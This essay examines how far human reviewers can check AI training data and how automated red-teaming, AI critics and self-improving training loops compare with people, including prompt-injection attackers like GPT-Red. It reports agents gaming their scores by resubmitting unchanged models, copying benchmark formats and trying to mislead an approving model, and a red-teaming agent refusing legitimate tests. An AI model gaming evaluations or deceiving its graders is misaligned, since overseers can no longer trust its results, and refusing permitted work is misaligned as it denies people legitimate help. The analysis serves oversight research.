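Ten reviewers who each read 20 conversations an hour for 30 hours a week can read 6,000 conversations a week. If those are a random sample and contain no defects, the defect rate is at most 0.05% by the 3/n bound. There could still be up to 500 defects in a million examples, or 50,000 in a hundred million.

The same 6,000 reads are enough at any size if the developer only needs to estimate the defect rate, but limiting the number of defects takes more reading as the dataset grows. If N is the number of examples and D is the largest number of defects the developer will accept, the required number of clean reads is about:

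n = 3N / D

With D = 500 faulty examples, reviewers would need to read 6,000 examples from a dataset of one million and 600,000 from a dataset of a hundred million. The first check would take ten reviewers a week, and the second would take 1,000 reviewers a week. Backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that the number of faulty examples does matter for some faults.

Finding every defect is even less feasible. Reading a hundred million conversations once would take five million hours, or about 320 years for the ten reviewers. At $50 an hour, roughly what the Project Lily reviewer earned, that would cost $250 million. Reviewers who catch 70% of defects would still leave 3,000 of every 10,000 in the data.

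A weekly sample is cheap by comparison, at $15,000 for 300 hours. Specialists cost more. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced AI safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, the same 300 hours would cost $45,000. Difficult or long material also takes more time per item, and each new domain needs its own sample.

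| What ten reviewers read in a week | Time per item | Items read | Upper bound on the defect rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 3 minutes | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Ordinary conversations from 100 domains | 3 minutes | 60 per domain | 5% in each domain |
| Security samples | 45 minutes | 400 | 0.75% |
| Long agent transcripts | 2 hours | 150 | 2% |

The 45 minutes is the upper figure that a practitioner gave Kapania and colleagues for a hired security expert. The two hours is an assumption, but some transcripts are very long. Chen and colleagues' agents produced transcripts that were too long for a model to read at once, so they had the model read them in parts.

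### Automated red-teaming against people

Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people can. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the two on Crucible, a site where the security company Dreadnode sets challenges in attacking AI systems. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Full automation did better (76.9%) than a mixture of automated and manual work (63.1%). When people succeeded by hand, they were often faster, by a factor of about five at the median.

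Only 3 to 5% of users automated anything, and they were probably more skilled than the rest, so automation may have helped less than these figures suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open competitions attract many beginners, whose average success rate is a poor guide to what experts can do. Automated methods may also make orders of magnitude more attempts, so success per attempt can understate their effectiveness.

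Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report a closer comparison of human and model attackers in *GPT-Red*. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The researchers took scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming challenge, removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

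This is strong evidence that a model can beat people at a task people have already defined, although the model's developer ran the test. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not cover.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 challenge. One attack appeared to succeed, but a person inspected the result and found a grading error. In other tests, with attacks or situations held out of training, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The old human attacks had become too easy to show where the model was still weak. People writing new attacks might have done better, because they could have adapted to GPT-5.6.

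Automated attackers also tend to repeat what works. According to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), earlier methods usually produced either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. The paper's method rewards attacks that differ from previous ones. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against one model often settled on a narrow type of attack, and that adding more target models helped.

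Researchers can measure variety only against what they already know. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage by how many of six threat categories an attacker reaches, and novelty by how far its attacks are from known ones. An attacker could therefore get full marks for coverage and still miss a category that isn't among the six.

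### Dreadnode's 674 attacks

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a Dreadnode agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses and runs attacks, and grades the answers. One operator used it to test Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025, against 68 harmful goals. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours.

The reported success rate is about 85%, but the detailed results list only 401 full successes (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The 85% matches 573 "findings", 152 of them low severity. Since 401, 20 and 152 add up to 573, the reported rate seems to count 152 refusals as successes.

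The same model wrote the attacks and judged them, which makes the grades harder to trust. Dreadnode also has a commercial interest in the result, because the paper describes the company's own platform. The paper claims that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, but it includes no comparison with expert red-teamers and estimates that a full assessment will take days.

Dheekonda was more cautious in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. He said skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of system with little history of attacks. The agent also sometimes refuses to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model treats the goal as harmful. Highly aligned models refuse tests on subjects such as self-harm, which was also one of the less common subjects in Anthropic's 2022 campaign.

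Faster attacks create more work for reviewers. At three minutes each, checking the 573 findings would take one person about 29 hours, almost ten times as long as the attacks took. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), people confirmed only 19 (6%) of the 312 failures that an automated test had flagged. That rate may be unusually low, but a team that skipped the human check and turned all 312 into corrective data would have corrected 293 answers that people did not judge to be failures.

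Automation saves the most human time when people have already defined the failure and a program can easily confirm it, such as an agent sending private data to the wrong address. It saves much less when someone has to read each answer to decide whether it was harmful.

### AI critics that help reviewers

A model can also help reviewers by pointing out possible faults. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, which it trained to find bugs in code, partly using bugs that contractors had inserted. Reviewers who used it wrote more thorough critiques than those working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself.

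Code is well suited to this because a reviewer can often run it to see whether a reported bug is real. Later evidence from less clear-cut tasks is discouraging. In a test by Schroeder and colleagues, suggested labels swayed people without saving them time. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on data for AI in education, cites an experiment in which a model's suggestions made people less accurate when the model was wrong.

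Both experiments tested suggested labels. A critique may do less harm because it gives the reviewer a reason to check. *Modernizing Ground Truth* also describes a system in which a second model picks out the labels that look least reliable and people redo only those. This directed review saves time but can miss errors that both models are confident about.

Suppose an excellent critic doubled reviewers' reading speed and raised the share of defects they caught from 70% to 100%. The ten reviewers' weekly work would rise from the equivalent of 4,200 perfect reads to 12,000, slightly less than three times as much. That would be a large gain for a team with a fixed dataset, but it would not offset growth from one million examples to a hundred million.

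### Loops that find and fix failures

Some researchers have automated most of the cycle from finding a failure to retraining the model. In *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), automated attackers try to make a model give unsafe answers, and an AI judge keeps the attacks that work. A system guided by GPT-4o tries combinations of attack data and training methods in short runs, then trains the most promising ones in full. The safest version becomes the target for the next round if it is safer than the current model and still passes tests of instruction-following and over-refusal.

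Zheng and colleagues ran the loop on four models. On average, a multi-turn attack method not used in the loop's training succeeded 86% of the time before the loop ran and 31% after. The loop stopped after one to three successful rounds on each model because no further version passed the tests.

The side effects varied. One model lost about five percentage points on a difficult science test. On XSTest, two models answered more harmless requests than before and two answered slightly fewer. But XSTest missed most of the over-refusal in the WildTeaming experiment, so testing with harmless requests that resemble the loop's attacks would be a better check.

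Chen and colleagues gave their AI agents more freedom. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. They read the literature, proposed training methods, wrote the code and built the data, then trained a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt. They were scored on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

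For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures that people worked on. At about $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for that long would have cost roughly $130 in model use, excluding training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Anthropic treats the experiment as evidence for having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

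People still made many of the important decisions in both projects:

| | Zheng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People chose | The initial harmful requests, the attack and training methods, and the tests a new version must pass | The ten failures, the benchmarks, the training budget and the rules on data |
| Models did | The attacks, the safety grading and the search for a training recipe | The literature review, the training methods and data, and the monitoring for cheating |

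Neither loop can deliberately fix a failure that its tests don't measure. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. They suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into an automated test. A red-teamer's finding could then start a cycle of corrections, but a mistake in the finding would misdirect the whole cycle.

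### Checking the automated researchers

A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the model that approved proposals. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. None of the methods that the researchers reported as best came from cheating.

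The monitor used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that the model does not recognise. People could check by reading a random 200 of the 1,562 transcripts in which the monitor caught nothing. If they found no cheating, the rate across all 1,562 would be at most about 1.5%, or 23 transcripts. At two hours per transcript, the ten reviewers would need a little over a week.

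The agents also had to write a short paper on each method before testing it, and a model checked the paper against the code. This makes it much easier for a person to understand what an agent tried. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many faults people would catch by reading the papers.

In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, made training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on simulated safety audits, compared with 72% for the released model. The same kind of audit guided the search and measured the result, so the 65% may overstate the improvement. The early version had also received some alignment training beforehand.

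The winning dataset contained only about 2,400 examples, which the ten reviewers could read in 12 hours each. If small datasets work this well more generally, people could read all the data in this part of post-training. They would still need other checks for hidden traits and missing data.

### Whether a small human share matters

People can also write a small part of the training data. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) tested how much this helps on eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. Ashok and May kept the amount of training data fixed, gradually replaced human-written examples with examples from GPT-3.5, and trained a model on each mixture.

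Ashok and May found that replacing up to 90% of the human data with synthetic data made models only slightly worse, but replacing the last 10% hurt performance much more. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones reliably improved the results. For one dataset, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding more than 17,000 synthetic ones. At that rate, a human example would be worth up to about 85 times the price of a synthetic one, though they warn against taking such estimates literally.

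A few human examples may have helped partly by teaching the models the style of the test. The test examples came from the same human-written datasets as the human training examples. Synthetic questions were longer than human ones, and synthetic examples copied more wording from the source text.

These results are weak evidence about values. There is usually a right answer to whether a text supports a claim, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a reply is condescending. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare harmful behaviour. Ashok and May tested human writing, so their results cannot show what reviewers add by reading synthetic examples and rejecting some.

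Later work on alignment data gives less reason to think that some of the data must come from people. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison, synthetic preference data did better than human data at equal spending. In Chen and colleagues' study, 74% of the methods trained a model partly on its own answers, and the winning dataset for Opus 4.8 came from simple templates and public datasets. These models improved without anyone writing new examples, but people had chosen what counted as an improvement.

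A better test would keep the size of an alignment dataset fixed, vary the human share from 0% to 10%, and have people who wrote none of the data judge how the resulting models behave in new situations.

### How people should spend their time

One argument for keeping people involved is that they notice problems nobody has defined. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. The strongest human participant beat the models, while others appeared to do badly. This was partly because the labelling scheme was inconsistent, which the participants' reasoning revealed. The models had applied the instructions as written. An AI grader could apply a flawed principle just as consistently, which would hide the flaw.

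Models can find inconsistencies when asked to look for them, as Xie and colleagues showed with OpenAI's Model Spec. They can also produce unusual ideas. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, another model rated the winning methods for two failures 64 and 66 for novelty, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. But these methods were new ways to fix known failures. People currently have a better record of discovering new kinds of failure, partly because they use the models for so many purposes.

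Another view is that people should mainly calibrate AI graders by checking a small sample and using it to measure or correct the graders' errors. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) supports this view with a large replication study, in which labels from language models led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31 to 50% of cases. As few as 100 human labels prevented false positives better than sophisticated corrections that relied on models. *Modernizing Ground Truth* describes a test in which at least three people label 50 to 100 examples, to see whether a model matches the group as well as an individual person does. At 20 examples an hour, three people could label 100 examples each in 15 hours of combined work.

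Such a small sample will usually contain no rare defects, so a grader that approves everything could look perfect unless the team adds defects that people have already confirmed. The team also has to repeat the test for each domain and each new grader. Testing 100 domains would take 1,500 hours, or five weeks for the ten reviewers. A large developer could manage that, and it is probably a better use of routine reviewing time than reading more ordinary conversations, as long as some random spot-checks continue.

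A more pessimistic view is that a small human check can make developers overconfident. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so people and AI agents may miss the same systematic errors, and developers could wrongly believe they had aligned a model. The same could happen in post-training if a dataset passed human review, an AI grader and a benchmark because none of them could detect its main fault. In a related warning about Dreadnode's results, Help Net Security says that a dashboard with 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for security.

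This objection is serious when reviewers cannot reliably judge what they read, such as a long research transcript with a subtle error. It is weaker when the fault is obvious, as when a response gives a marathon plan to someone with chest pain. Dropping the human check would leave the shared errors in place and also let through the faults that people recognise.

Developers can limit the false comfort by publishing the details of each check. Suppose a developer reports that reviewers read 6,000 random conversations, found no real defects, caught 70% of the defects planted to test them, and read no agent transcripts. Readers could work out that a hundred million conversations might contain about 71,000 defects, and that the reviewers had not checked the agents' work.
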